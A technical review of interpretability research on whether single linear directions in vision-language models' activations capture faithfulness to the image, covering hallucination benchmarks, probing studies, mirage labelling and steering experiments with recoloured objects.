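# Do single linear directions capture faithfulness to perceptual input in multimodal models?

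## The question and the tools used to answer it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so a user can ask it a question about a photograph. Its answer usually depends on the photograph, but sometimes it names an object that is not there or gives a stock answer that the photograph contradicts. Researchers have asked whether a single axis in the model's internal numbers has answers faithful to the image towards one end and invented answers towards the other. A developer who found such an axis could use an answer's position on it to flag inventions, or shift the model's internal numbers along it to prevent them.

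An answer is faithful to the image, or grounded, if it depends on what the image shows and agrees with it. If a model calls an ordinary banana yellow without using the picture, its answer is correct but not grounded. In computer vision, "grounding" also has a narrower meaning, which is locating the part of a picture that matches a phrase. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) surveys work of that kind.

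### From a blue banana to the word "yellow"

Some VLMs answer "yellow" when shown a photograph of a banana recoloured blue and asked what colour the banana is. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case and examines it in ten open models.

Most current VLMs have the three parts that Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit describe: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each square into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. The connector, or projector, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA-Next, an open model that turns up throughout this literature, the projector is a small two-layer network between an encoder called CLIP and a language model called Vicuna. What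 comes out is a run of visual tokens, which take their place in the sequence beside the text tokens of the question. (Some designs keep the image vectors outside the sequence and give the language model extra layers that draw on them.)

Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer of the language model adds its output. Attention heads copy information from some positions to others. In the blue banana example, the evidence for "blue" enters across many image positions, but the model produces its answer from the last position in the sequence, so attention heads have to copy the evidence there. At the final layer, the model compares the last position's vector with every word in its vocabulary and gives each word a score, called a logit. It answers "yellow" if that word scores higher than "blue".

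An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. Anyone who claims to have found a direction "in the model" has found it at a particular layer and position, and that choice matters a good deal.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that a model can misreport a colour, such as the banana's, even when it has encoded it. A tenth of the way through the network, a simple linear classifier could already recover the visual attribute with an AUC above 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It did almost equally well on the images that the model went on to misreport. How strongly a model encoded the attribute barely predicted whether it would answer correctly (a correlation of 0.20), but the gap between the two words' scores at the final layer predicted it well (0.85). So when the model answers incorrectly, information for both answers is present, but the wrong word gets the higher score.

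### Three failures under one name

Studies of "hallucination" or "unfaithfulness" in VLMs cover at least three kinds of failure, and there is no strong reason to expect them to share a cause.

Naming absent objects has been studied the longest. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) found invented objects in 7.4% to 17.7% of the captions that models of the day wrote for a standard test set. One caption described a nonexistent fork beside a plate of broccoli. A model that used only the preceding words ranked "fork" as the most likely next word, while a model that used only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. Captioning models that hallucinated more also tended to make this kind of error, which reliance on common word patterns would produce.

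To count such errors, they introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those in the picture. It reports the share of mentioned objects that are absent and the share of sentences that mention an absent object. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) showed that the measure is sensitive to the wording of the instruction. Two instructions with nearly the same meaning moved one model's share of hallucinating captions from 32.7% to 62.7%. The paper's alternative, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, by overall frequency, or by how often they appear alongside the objects in the picture. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines free description with yes-or-no questions on 1,004 images, and asks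 about attributes and relations as well as existence. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still scores models with CHAIR, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses POPE.

The banana example belongs to a different group of errors. Nothing is missing from the picture, and the model identifies the object correctly, but it reports its prior knowledge, which is what it learned about such objects in training, instead of what the image shows. The usual test set is Visual CounterFact, from *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025). It has 575 images in which everyday objects are recoloured and 877 in which their relative sizes are reversed, each with an unaltered counterpart.

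The remaining failure is answering without using the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 questions about images without providing the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The paper distinguishes these "mirages", in which a model invents the input itself, from hallucinations, which add false details to a real input. Accuracy does not show whether a model used the image, because across six benchmarks the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual scores without one. Models can also answer without using an image that is present, but researchers have to infer this, for instance by comparing a model's answers with and without the image, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) does.

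*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that a model that ignores the image can do almost as well on the standard training objective as one that uses it, which is a plausible explanation for mirages. Training data never include a missing or mismatched image, so more data of the same sort will not distinguish the two models.

A single direction fits the banana example best, because an answer from the image competes with an answer from memory. One number, the relative weight of image and memory, could determine which answer the model gives, and it could work the same way for bananas, strawberries and fire engines. This is a guess about how the model works, but a single direction could represent a weight of this kind.

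Absent objects are harder to handle because the error can arise in either the language model or the vision encoder. If "fork" comes from learned word patterns, the case resembles the banana, and the same direction might detect it. If the encoder instead turns a shadow into vectors that look like a bench, the language model's output accurately reflects bad input, and its activations may contain nothing for a direction to detect. CHAIR and POPE count both errors alike, so a direction fitted to their labels is fitted to a mixture of the two.

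Mirages raise a different difficulty, because whether an answer used the image depends on what the model would have answered had the image been different. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* defines image use this way, with a quantity that is zero exactly when the distribution of answers does not change with the image. No single activation has to record this dependence. A classifier can easily detect whether an image is present, because the visual tokens are either in the sequence or not, but a classifier that does this well may provide no information about whether the model used an image it was given.

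### Visual errors in late 2026

Much of the evidence on directions comes from open models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so it helps to know which errors newer models still make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary questions, somewhat more than half of them with images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%.

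Only 8% of wrong answers, including those to text riddles, answered the familiar version of a question and missed the changed detail, as in the banana example. An AI judge assigned these labels, and some model had already failed each question, so the proportions describe this test more than everyday use. Another benchmark, *HumanSightBench* (2026), also reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

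Extra reasoning does little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score for getting whole groups of related questions right every time rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. This fits the idea that many visual errors occur before reasoning begins. If so, a direction that controls whether a model relies on the image or its memory would not affect them. Outside researchers cannot easily check this because they lack access to closed models' activations.

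### Why anyone expects a direction

The expectation of a linear direction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature has a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version is false because language models represent some features, such as the days of the week, on a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version has plenty of support, including reports of linear directions for truthfulness and hallucination in text-only models. But it is almost impossible to refute, and it doesn't settle whether a particular feature, such as faithfulness to an image, has a linear direction.

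Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a linear direction captures a feature has a definite meaning only for a specified model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. Their best example is a small network that other researchers trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers were 62–75% accurate at identifying stones as black or white, but 99% accurate when the labels were "mine" or "yours". The information was present, but under a different description. Similarly, a poor result for "hallucinated or not" might mean that the model has no such feature, or that the label does not match the feature it has.

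Linear structure is well established for the content of images. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) averaged LLaVA-Next's residual stream over the image positions and trained linear classifiers to sort the pictured objects into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The classifiers did about as well as ones built on dedicated vision models. The researchers then subtracted one category's average activation from another's and added the difference at every image position. When they pushed the activations for a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, still outdoors. The effect was strongest in early and middle layers. After layer 12, wiping the image positions entirely barely affected the coherence of the descriptions, which suggests that the model had already moved the relevant information to the text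 positions.

This is good evidence that a VLM can represent visual facts as directions that affect its output, but much weaker evidence about faithfulness, which is a relation between those facts and the answer. If anything, the pizza result is a reason for caution, because adding the direction made the model fluently describe food that was not in the photograph, with plausible surroundings. A direction can represent content without indicating whether that content came from the image.

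### Five claims in one sentence

The statement that a single direction captures faithfulness combines at least five claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

1. The difference can be read linearly. A linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, tells grounded from ungrounded answers on examples outside its training set.
2. One dimension is enough. A probe for a two-way label always yields one direction, so a successful probe does not show this. A better test is to remove the direction, train a new probe on what is left, and see whether it falls to chance.
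3. Changing the activation along the direction changes behaviour, so that the model's answers follow the image more or less closely.
4. The change affects little else. The model stays fluent, still answers other questions correctly and still mentions the objects that are really there.
5. All of this holds across tasks and positions, with the same direction and no refitting.

The most familiar mistake is to assume that a direction that can be used to read faithfulness can also be used to change it. A probe can find a pattern that the model never uses, which is why Rajaram and colleagues followed their probes with interventions. A less obvious mistake is to assume that one dimension is enough. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a linear feature can occupy a plane or a larger subspace. Faithfulness might have one direction for colour,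 another for counting and a third for whether an object exists, and a probe trained on all three would return some compromise between them.

Side effects matter because they can improve the usual scores. A model can lower its CHAIR score by describing less, so Wang and colleagues also measure how many of the real objects a description covers. Li and colleagues found that one early model answered "yes" to 96% of POPE's random questions. A direction that only makes "no" more likely can raise such a model's score without helping it use the image better.

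A direction found at one point in a network may not hold at another, because two vectors with the same number of dimensions need not share a coordinate system. Yao and colleagues argue that carrying a direction between two points where activations are read requires an explicit map, and that reusing the same numbers is not enough. The problem is even more obvious between two different models.

### The arithmetic

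In this section, h is an activation and d is a direction, a vector of length 1. The dot product h·d multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. It gives the projection of h onto d, which is how far h extends along d.

A logistic probe turns a weighted sum into a probability that the answer is grounded:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is close to 1 on grounded examples and close to 0 on the others. The probe's direction is w divided by its length.

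A difference-of-means direction needs no such fitting. Average the activations over grounded examples, average them over ungrounded ones, subtract, and scale to length 1:

v = mean(h, grounded) − mean(h, ungrounded), d = v / ‖v‖

The two groups can also come from different questions about one image. Golovanevsky and colleagues show the model a picture of a blue strawberry, ask "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?", and average the difference between the activations at the last text token.

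Steering adds a multiple α of the direction while the model runs, and directional ablation removes whatever the activation has along it:

steering: h becomes h + αd

ablation: h becomes h − (h·d)d

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Let the activation be h = (3, 1) and the direction be d = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·d = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose projection on d is zero. Steering with α = 2 adds (1.2, 1.6) and gives (4.2, 2.6), whose projection on d is 4.6. Neither operation changes the part of h at right angles to d.

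A probe with w = d and b = −2 gives the original activation a probability of 0.65, the steered one 0.93 and the ablated one 0.12. These shifts follow from the arithmetic and would occur even in a network that never used d, so only a change in the model's answers is evidence that the model uses d.

Ablation sets the projection onto a direction to zero, which is not necessarily a neutral value. If projections are around 4 for grounded answers and around 2 for ungrounded ones, ablation gives every activation a projection that neither group normally has, and performance might drop for that reason alone. Some experiments therefore set the projection to a chosen value, such as one group's average.

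Steering and ablation also test different things. Steering depends on the length and sign of the push, while ablation depends only on the line that d lies along, so d and −d give the same result. Yao and colleagues note that a well-known study of refusal in language models used one difference-of-means vector for both and reported the two results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Using the vector both ways was legitimate, but the two results support different claims.

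Probes and mean differences can also point in different directions. Suppose both start as (0.6, 0.8), and then the first entry of every activation doubles, as if someone had changed the units on that axis. The first entry of the mean difference also doubles, giving (1.2, 0.8). The probe's first entry must halve to keep its readings the same, giving (0.3, 0.8). The two vectors now point about 36 degrees apart, although the activations carry the same information as before. So a direction could, without contradiction, read grounding very well and steer it badly, or the reverse.

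## Probing studies of whether grounding can be read from activations

A probe for grounding has to detect whether a model's answer depends on the image, which is much harder to label than something the image contains, such as the colour of a banana. Nobody can tell from a single answer whether the model used the image. Researchers therefore train probes on proxies, such as whether the answer was wrong or whether it stayed the same without the image, and much of what the probes find depends on the proxy they choose.

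### Image content behind wrong answers

The recoloured-banana study by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues is mainly about content. It used 493 recoloured objects and 727 reversed sizes from Visual CounterFact. At every layer, the researchers applied the "logit lens", which treats the activation at the last position as if it came from the final layer and converts it into word scores. This shows how deep in the network the score for "blue" permanently overtakes the score for "yellow". In the seven smaller models, the crossover for colour came between 36% and 71% of the way through the network.

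The models ranked differently on size than on colour, which the researchers take as a hint that the two conflicts have separate pathways. Separate pathways would make it harder for a single direction to capture both, but the size questions are weak evidence. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger, agreement fell to 48–54%, about chance.

The colour results are stronger. For each image, the researchers measured the distance between the activations for the recoloured and ordinary objects. In all ten models, the average distance was similar for correct and wrong answers, with the ratio of correct to wrong ranging from 0.81 in LLaVA-v1.5-13B to 1.20. The linear probes gave similar results. A tenth of the way through LLaVA-Next, the probe's average confidence in the visible attribute was 0.517 for correct answers and 0.521 for wrong ones, and in InternVL2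 it was 0.958 and 0.961. Encoding strength predicted which individual answers would be correct with an AUC of only 0.528.

So a direction for "blue" cannot also serve as a direction for faithfulness. It could still help detect errors, since there is good reason to suspect a mistake when a probe detects blue but the model answers "yellow". But this method needs a separate probe for every attribute, and it works even if no activation in the model represents the mismatch.

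The paper's best-known number, a correlation of 0.85, deserves less weight. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the visible colour outscored the usual one at the final layer, so the gap between those two scores nearly defines success. It is therefore unsurprising that the gap predicts success, and the correlation rests on seven models.

It is also unclear whether the probes detect colour. A probe that reaches an AUC of 1.000 a tenth of the way through InternVL2 might be distinguishing edited from unedited pictures by any trace the editing left. The paper acknowledges that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

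To test whether these activations affect the answer, the researchers copied activations from a run on the ordinary banana into a run on the blue one, at about the crossover layer. They did this in nine models with 100 images each. Copying the activations at every position changed 60–84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one, while copying only those at the last position changed 0–1%. Copying only the text positions had almost no effect. Copying only the image positions had nearly the full effect in most models, but 70% of it in Qwen2-VL and 81% in InternVL2.

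The 60–84% result shows little about how a model settles a conflict between image and memory, because later layers work only from the output of the layer below. Once every position holds the ordinary banana's activations, the rest of the network is in effect processing a yellow banana, and "yellow" is the right answer. The split by position is more useful, because it suggests that the model keeps drawing colour evidence from the image positions after the crossover. A probe at the last position and a probe at the image positions may read different stages of the same process.

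At the end of the paper, the researchers tried to improve the accuracy of three models by steering them at every position with the difference between their mean activations on recoloured and ordinary images. On 293 held-out images, accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points in LLaVA-v1.5 and by 3.4 points in both InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL. Adjusting 100 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many simpler components, raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points.

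These results come from the best of the five layers tested in each model, and the 3.8 comes from 14 answers that improved and 3 that got worse. The vector separates odd-looking pictures from ordinary ones. Even with a larger gain, it would be unclear whether the vector made the models rely more on the image or only made the image look stranger.

### When the model misses what a probe can read

Editing traces are less of a worry in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rendered driving scenes in a simulator, so the images in each set differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present or whether a truck's left or right blinker is on. The distance to the object ranged from 5 to 50 metres. They trained linear probes on every layer of five models with fewer than 4 billion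 parameters, one of them in two versions, and tested the probes on a simulated town that was not in the training images.

Probe accuracy depended heavily on the concept. At short range, probes could detect a pedestrian or a traffic barrel almost perfectly by the middle-to-late layers of the image encoder, but they were less accurate from 30 metres on. For the blinker, probes on the encoder's averaged activations scored close to zero, on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%. Short-range accuracy then jumped from about 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. Probes could not read a pedestrian's walking direction well from any layer of the language model.

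The researchers then compared the probes with the models' own answers. They trained new probes on the last position of the final layer, so that probe and model used the same activations. They call it a "perceptual failure" when both fail, because the information is not there in linear form, and a "cognitive failure" when the probe succeeds but the model fails. The most striking cognitive failure was in InternVL3.5. When asked at 5 metres which blinker was on, the model did about as well as guessing, while the probe was close to perfect.

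A direction that controlled reliance on the image could help only with cognitive failures, and perhaps not with all of them. For example, a model might favour the word "left" so strongly that a lit right blinker always raises the score for "right" but never above the score for "left". A probe would still succeed because it had learned the correct threshold from hundreds of labelled images. The model's error would come from its bias towards a word, not from preferring its memory to the image.

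The researchers also compared the probes' directions, which they had used to alter the models' descriptions, by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles). Directions for the same concept were generally more alike than directions for different concepts. But in InternVL3.5 the directions for "a pedestrian is present" and "a barrel is present" were much less alike than in the other models, although both probes worked well. The researchers suspect that this model encodes which object is present more than whether any object is present. If the direction for presence can depend on the object, there is no strong reason to expect faithfulness, which is more abstract, to have the same direction for every kind of question.

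### Predicting wrong answers

A wrong answer is the easiest proxy for poor grounding. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucinations before the model generated any text. They asked eight open models 10,000 questions from six benchmarks and had GPT-4 label each answer as hallucinated or not. GPT-4's labels matched the human consensus on 97% of a sample of 200. They then trained small nonlinear networks on activations from three places: the image encoder's averaged output, the last image position and the last position of the question.

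In most models, the signal was clearest at the last position of the question, where the model has combined the image and the question. Final-layer probes at this position had an average AUC of 0.87, against 0.69 at each of the other two positions. In Gemma-3-12B, the AUC rose from 0.72 at the first layer tested to 0.93 at the last, while several other models peaked halfway or three-quarters of the way through. FastVLM-7B was the exception, with an AUC of 0.61, and its best probe read an image position.

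What the probes detect is less clear. Hallucination rates ranged from about 6% to 47% depending on the type of question, and were highest for questions about video and the order of events, so a probe could beat chance just by recognising the question type. In Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and Phi-4, the probes already reached 0.86 at the first layer tested, where the model can have done very little to compare the question with the image.

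Question type cannot fully explain the scores, because the average within attribute questions alone was still 0.86. It fell to 0.69 for questions about knowledge and identity and to 0.46 for video, slightly worse than guessing. Yes-or-no answers may explain some of the rest. They made up two-thirds of the set, and the model predicts the first word of its answer at the last position of the question. If "yes" is wrong more often than "no", a probe can improve its score by detecting which answer the model is about to give.

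A developer using these probes to flag hallucinations would also get false alarms. At the threshold with the best balance, the Gemma probe caught 71% of hallucinations, but only 57% of its warnings were correct. All of these probes were nonlinear, so their success is not evidence for a linear direction.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with how sharply a model's attention focuses on one part of the image, which many people find an intuitive sign of grounding. Across 3,090 questions, sharpness had almost no correlation with correctness. The correlation was 0.001 for the number of separate clusters in the attention map and −0.012 for the map's spread. The models did rely on the parts of the image they attended to, since masking the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by about 8 points for LLaVA-1.5 and about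 11 for PaliGemma. But a model can attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, PaliGemma's attention was tightly focused on a picture of a dog with a plainly visible red collar, and it answered that the dog had no collar.

On POPE's hardest questions, probes on the hidden states reached AUCs of 0.956 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.738 for PaliGemma and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the models' own confidence in their answers.

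Those figures warrant caution. The paper reports the same three scores, to three decimal places, for a set of 90 open-ended questions, and these seem unlikely to be separate measurements. On two other benchmarks, the probes scored between 0.72 and 0.85, and the models' own confidence scored higher than the probes in three of six comparisons.

The case for linearity is even weaker. The paper concludes that reliability lies in a linear subspace of the final residual stream, but in its own comparison of methods, a linear probe on the last hidden state scored only 0.620, while checking whether ten sampled answers agreed scored 0.784. A version for the ICML 2026 conference, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* by Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, makes the narrower claim that hidden states are a better guide to reliability than the sharpness of attention alone. The evidence supports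 that claim.

Both studies also label answers only by whether they are right, so a correct answer from memory counts as a success.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

A label closer to grounding comes from the mirage experiments of Asadi and colleagues, who suggested comparing a model's answers with and without the image. They argue that if removing the image barely changes the answers, the model was not basing them on the image.

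Their results show how hard the problem would be to spot any other way. They trained a small text-only model on the largest public set of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

The researchers also told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess. Its accuracy was markedly lower than when they asked the same questions as if an image were there. They take this as a hint that answering from an imagined image is a different process from guessing, which matters for the search for a direction.

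*Mirage Probes* turns the comparison into a label and trains probes to predict it. The final experiments used two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and three benchmarks. VQA-RAD has short questions about radiology images. MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA have expert-level multiple-choice questions, and those in MedXpertQA are all medical.

The researchers asked each question twice, once with the image and once without, and labelled the answer given with the image as follows:

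- It is mirage-like if both responses reach the same answer in similar words. The measure of similarity compares word counts and has to exceed 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- It is non-mirage-like if the model, when it had no image, said that it was uncertain or could not answer.
- It is ambiguous, and left out, if the model answered confidently without the image but answered differently with it.

To keep probes from picking up on topic or phrasing, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword every question four times. Small changes in wording sometimes flipped the label. When the five versions of a question produced at least one answer with each label, the researchers kept one pair, so that both answers concerned the same image and nearly the same question. This left only 738 paired answers for Qwen and 164 for Ovis, and only 18 of Ovis's came from MedXpertQA.

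Next they fed each conversation, including the response, back through the model and averaged the activations over groups of positions, such as the words of the response. They trained four types of probe on these averages: a linear probe, a two-layer nonlinear network, a linear probe that took all layers at once, and a "difference probe", which was a linear probe on the activation with the image minus the activation without it. As a check on wording, they also trained a Naive Bayes classifier on only the words and word pairs in the response.

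The table gives accuracy in percent for probes trained on the paired answers, using the residual stream. Guessing would score 50.

| Model and benchmark | Linear | Nonlinear | All layers | Difference | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 75.0 | 72.2 | 67.0 | 97.4 | 61.9 |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 62.6 | 58.2 | 90.8 | 57.7 |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
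| Ovis, all three | 72.2 | 72.8 | 64.0 | 91.8 | 64.9 |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0 | 72.4 | 67.4 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 57.8 | 59.6 | 53.4 | 79.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 57.2 | 57.4 | 50.6 | 76.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen, all three | 61.2 | 60.4 | 57.0 | 77.4 | 52.2 |

The paper concludes that mirage behaviour is linearly decodable, that the difference probes recover it most cleanly, and that surface wording does not explain it.

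### How much of the accuracy is built in

The difference probes score highest but are the weakest evidence, because they can separate the two classes without detecting how the model used the image. Each label comes from comparing the model's responses with and without the image, and the probe's input is the difference between the activations for those same two responses. In the mirage-like class, the responses are nearly identical by definition, so the difference should contain little that reflects wording. In the other class, the model answers with the image but refuses or expresses doubt without it, so the difference reflects that change in wording.

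The published results are not enough to determine how much of the 71–97% comes from this. A program that applied the labelling rule to the two texts would score 100%, and the word-only baseline cannot settle the question because it was given only one response per example. A useful control would take the same differences from a separate text-only model given both responses. If those worked as well, the probe's accuracy would reflect the texts. The difference probe also has little practical use, because anyone who has run the model twice can compare the answers directly.

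The ordinary linear probes avoid this circularity because they use only the run with the image. They beat the word-only baseline in every row of the table, by 1 to 13 points. The paper claims that this holds at every site it probed in the network, but for Ovis on MedXpertQA, the linear probe on the output of the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one position at a time) scored 63.3%, below the baseline's 66.7%. Both scores are weak evidence because there were only nine pairs of answers to train on.

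On the larger sets, which include unpaired answers, the baseline beat the linear residual-stream probes on every benchmark for both models. For Qwen on MMMU-Pro, the baseline scored 81.5% and the probe 65.1%. Wording is therefore a serious confound, as the paper acknowledges for two of the benchmarks, and pairing the answers was worthwhile. Pairing may not have removed the confound, though, because activations averaged over the response also reflect its meaning and style, which individual words and word pairs only partly capture.

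The probes on attention heads look better, with 81% accuracy for Qwen on VQA-RAD. But each reported score is the highest test accuracy among all heads and attention outputs at all layers. With so many candidates and at most 100 test answers, the highest score will be high partly by luck.

Linearity is less settled than the paper suggests. It argues that the information must already be in linear form because nonlinear probes do no better than linear ones. That result holds on the paired answers, but on Qwen's larger set the nonlinear probes scored 72.7% over the three benchmarks together, compared with 59.0% for the linear probes. The nonlinear probes may have been relying on wording, since the baseline reached 72.8% there. Or they may need more examples than the pairs provide, in which case the tie on the paired answers is no evidence for linearity.

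The label can be wrong in both directions. A model that examines a picture of an ordinary banana and answers "yellow" will probably give the same answer without the picture, so the rule marks this grounded answer as a mirage. The rule can also mark an ungrounded answer as grounded, because it depends on how the model responded without an image and not on how it used the one it was given.

The discarded group includes cases where the answer changed when the image was removed, which is the clearest sign that the image mattered. The researchers left these cases out because the answer given with the image could also be a mirage, triggered by the mere presence of an image. That worry is fair, but they also tried counting these cases as mirages and, separately, using a different test for grounded answers. Both changes lowered probe accuracy substantially, and the researchers kept the rule that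 gave the highest accuracy.

### One kind of mirage or two

*Mirage Probes* proposes that its label mixes two kinds of behaviour. In one, called "textual biases", the model ignores the visual side and answers from patterns in the question. In the other, called "spurious images", it builds a false internal picture and answers from it. The paper supposes that the two have different directions in activation space, which would explain why probes did better on VQA-RAD, where most cases should be spurious images, than on benchmarks with a mixture. If this is right, there is no single direction for mirages even within one model.

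The evidence for the split is weak. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that led to mirages needed the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. But it gave nearly the same verdict on the VQA-RAD questions that did not lead to mirages, so the 98% reflects the benchmark more than the behaviour. Probes trained separately on questions that needed the image and questions that did not had accuracies between 58% and 61%. If conflicting directions were the problem, separating the questions should have raised accuracy. The paper's explanation is that people and models need the image for different things.

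To measure the model's side, the researchers introduced the Prior Harnessing Index. It compares the probability that a model gives the correct answer after reading the question with the probability it gives after reading only "What is the answer?":

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question text typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the text typically cut the probability by about a third. This suggests that helpful clues in the question contribute less to mirages on VQA-RAD than on MMMU-Pro, but it isn't evidence that the model has formed an internal image.

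Answers alone may be unable to settle the matter. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, a model with no image may behave as if it were averaging over the images that the question makes likely. With a for the answer, q for the question and v for a possible image, this gives

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) · p(v | q), summed over v

If the imagined images are as common as the real ones in training, the right-hand side is p(a | q), the probability of the answer given the question alone. A model that imagines pictures and a model that goes straight to the most likely answer would then give the same answers in the same proportions, and only evidence from inside the model could tell them apart. For example, one could train a content probe for fluid on the lung using real X-rays, then check whether it also responds when the model describes fluid in an X-ray it never received.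 *Mirage Probes* did not decode an imagined picture in this or any other way.

### What probing cannot settle

A probe can fail even when the activations contain the information it is looking for. In the driving study, when Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the encoder's activations over the whole image, probes for the blinker scored close to zero. When they averaged the left and right parts separately and gave the probe both averages, accuracy for Ovis2.5 at 5 metres rose to about 85%. Most probing studies average over positions to keep the data manageable, which could remove a grounding signal that depends on where things are in the image.

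*Mirage Probes* also left open whether one dimension is enough to capture grounding. The researchers did not remove their directions from the activations and train new probes on what remained, so several independent directions might each carry part of the signal.

The largest gap is the lack of causal evidence, since a model may never use the information a probe reads. *Mirage Probes* did not test its directions by steering, on the grounds that nobody can tell from an answer whether it was a mirage. Comparing several answers can provide evidence that a single answer can't. A researcher could steer the activations along the direction, ask the same question about two different images, and check whether the answers differ more than they do without steering.

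## Steering between what the image shows and what the model already knows

The best evidence for a single direction comes from experiments with pictures that contradict a model's prior knowledge, such as a picture of a blue strawberry. Several research groups have looked for a vector that switches a model between answering from the picture and answering from what it already knows.

This design avoids two of the probing studies' problems. The experimenter knows beforehand which source supports which answer, so the answer is good evidence of which source the model relied on. The picture also stays the same in both conditions, so a vector made by subtracting one condition from the other should contain little about how the picture looks. However, the wording of the prompt differs between conditions in the main experiments, so the vector may represent what the prompt asks for rather than how much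 the model relies on the image.

### "This strawberry" and "most strawberries"

Golovanevsky and colleagues first tested three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, without steering. When asked for the colour of "this" recoloured object, the models were right 82–84% of the time. When asked for the colour of "most" such objects with the same picture, they gave the usual colour only 38–47% of the time, compared with 84–87% when the object in the picture had not been recoloured. So on this test, the models more often mistakenly gave the pictured colour when asked about objects in general than the usual colour when asked about the pictured object.

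Each layer has its own vector, which is the average difference between that layer's "this" and "most" activations. Adding the vector at the last position pushes the model towards the image, and subtracting it pushes the model towards memory. The steering is applied across 4 to 12 consecutive layers. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched.

| Model | Colour, towards image | Colour, towards memory | Size, towards image | Size, towards memory |
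|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9 | 57.2 | 66.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6 | 56.8 | 85.5 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0 | 46.3 | 71.4 | 45.2 |

On average, steering towards the image switched 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers, while steering towards memory switched 53% and 42%. By comparison, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues built their vector from two sets of pictures instead of two prompts, and it raised accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points.

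These percentages are less impressive than they look because the researchers steered only examples the model had first got wrong. The starting score was therefore zero, and the results do not show how many correct answers the same steering would make wrong. The method also does not use strictly one direction, since each layer has its own vector and the researchers report a different range of layers for each model, task and direction of steering.

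The vector could also represent the difference between asking about one object ("this") and asking about a kind of object ("most"), with reliance on the image as a consequence. A model that answers "blue" when asked what color most strawberries are has answered a different question, and is no more faithful to its input. To separate the two possibilities, one could apply the vector to questions that are already about "this" object but that the model answers from memory, and count both the wrong answers it corrects and the correct answers it makes wrong.

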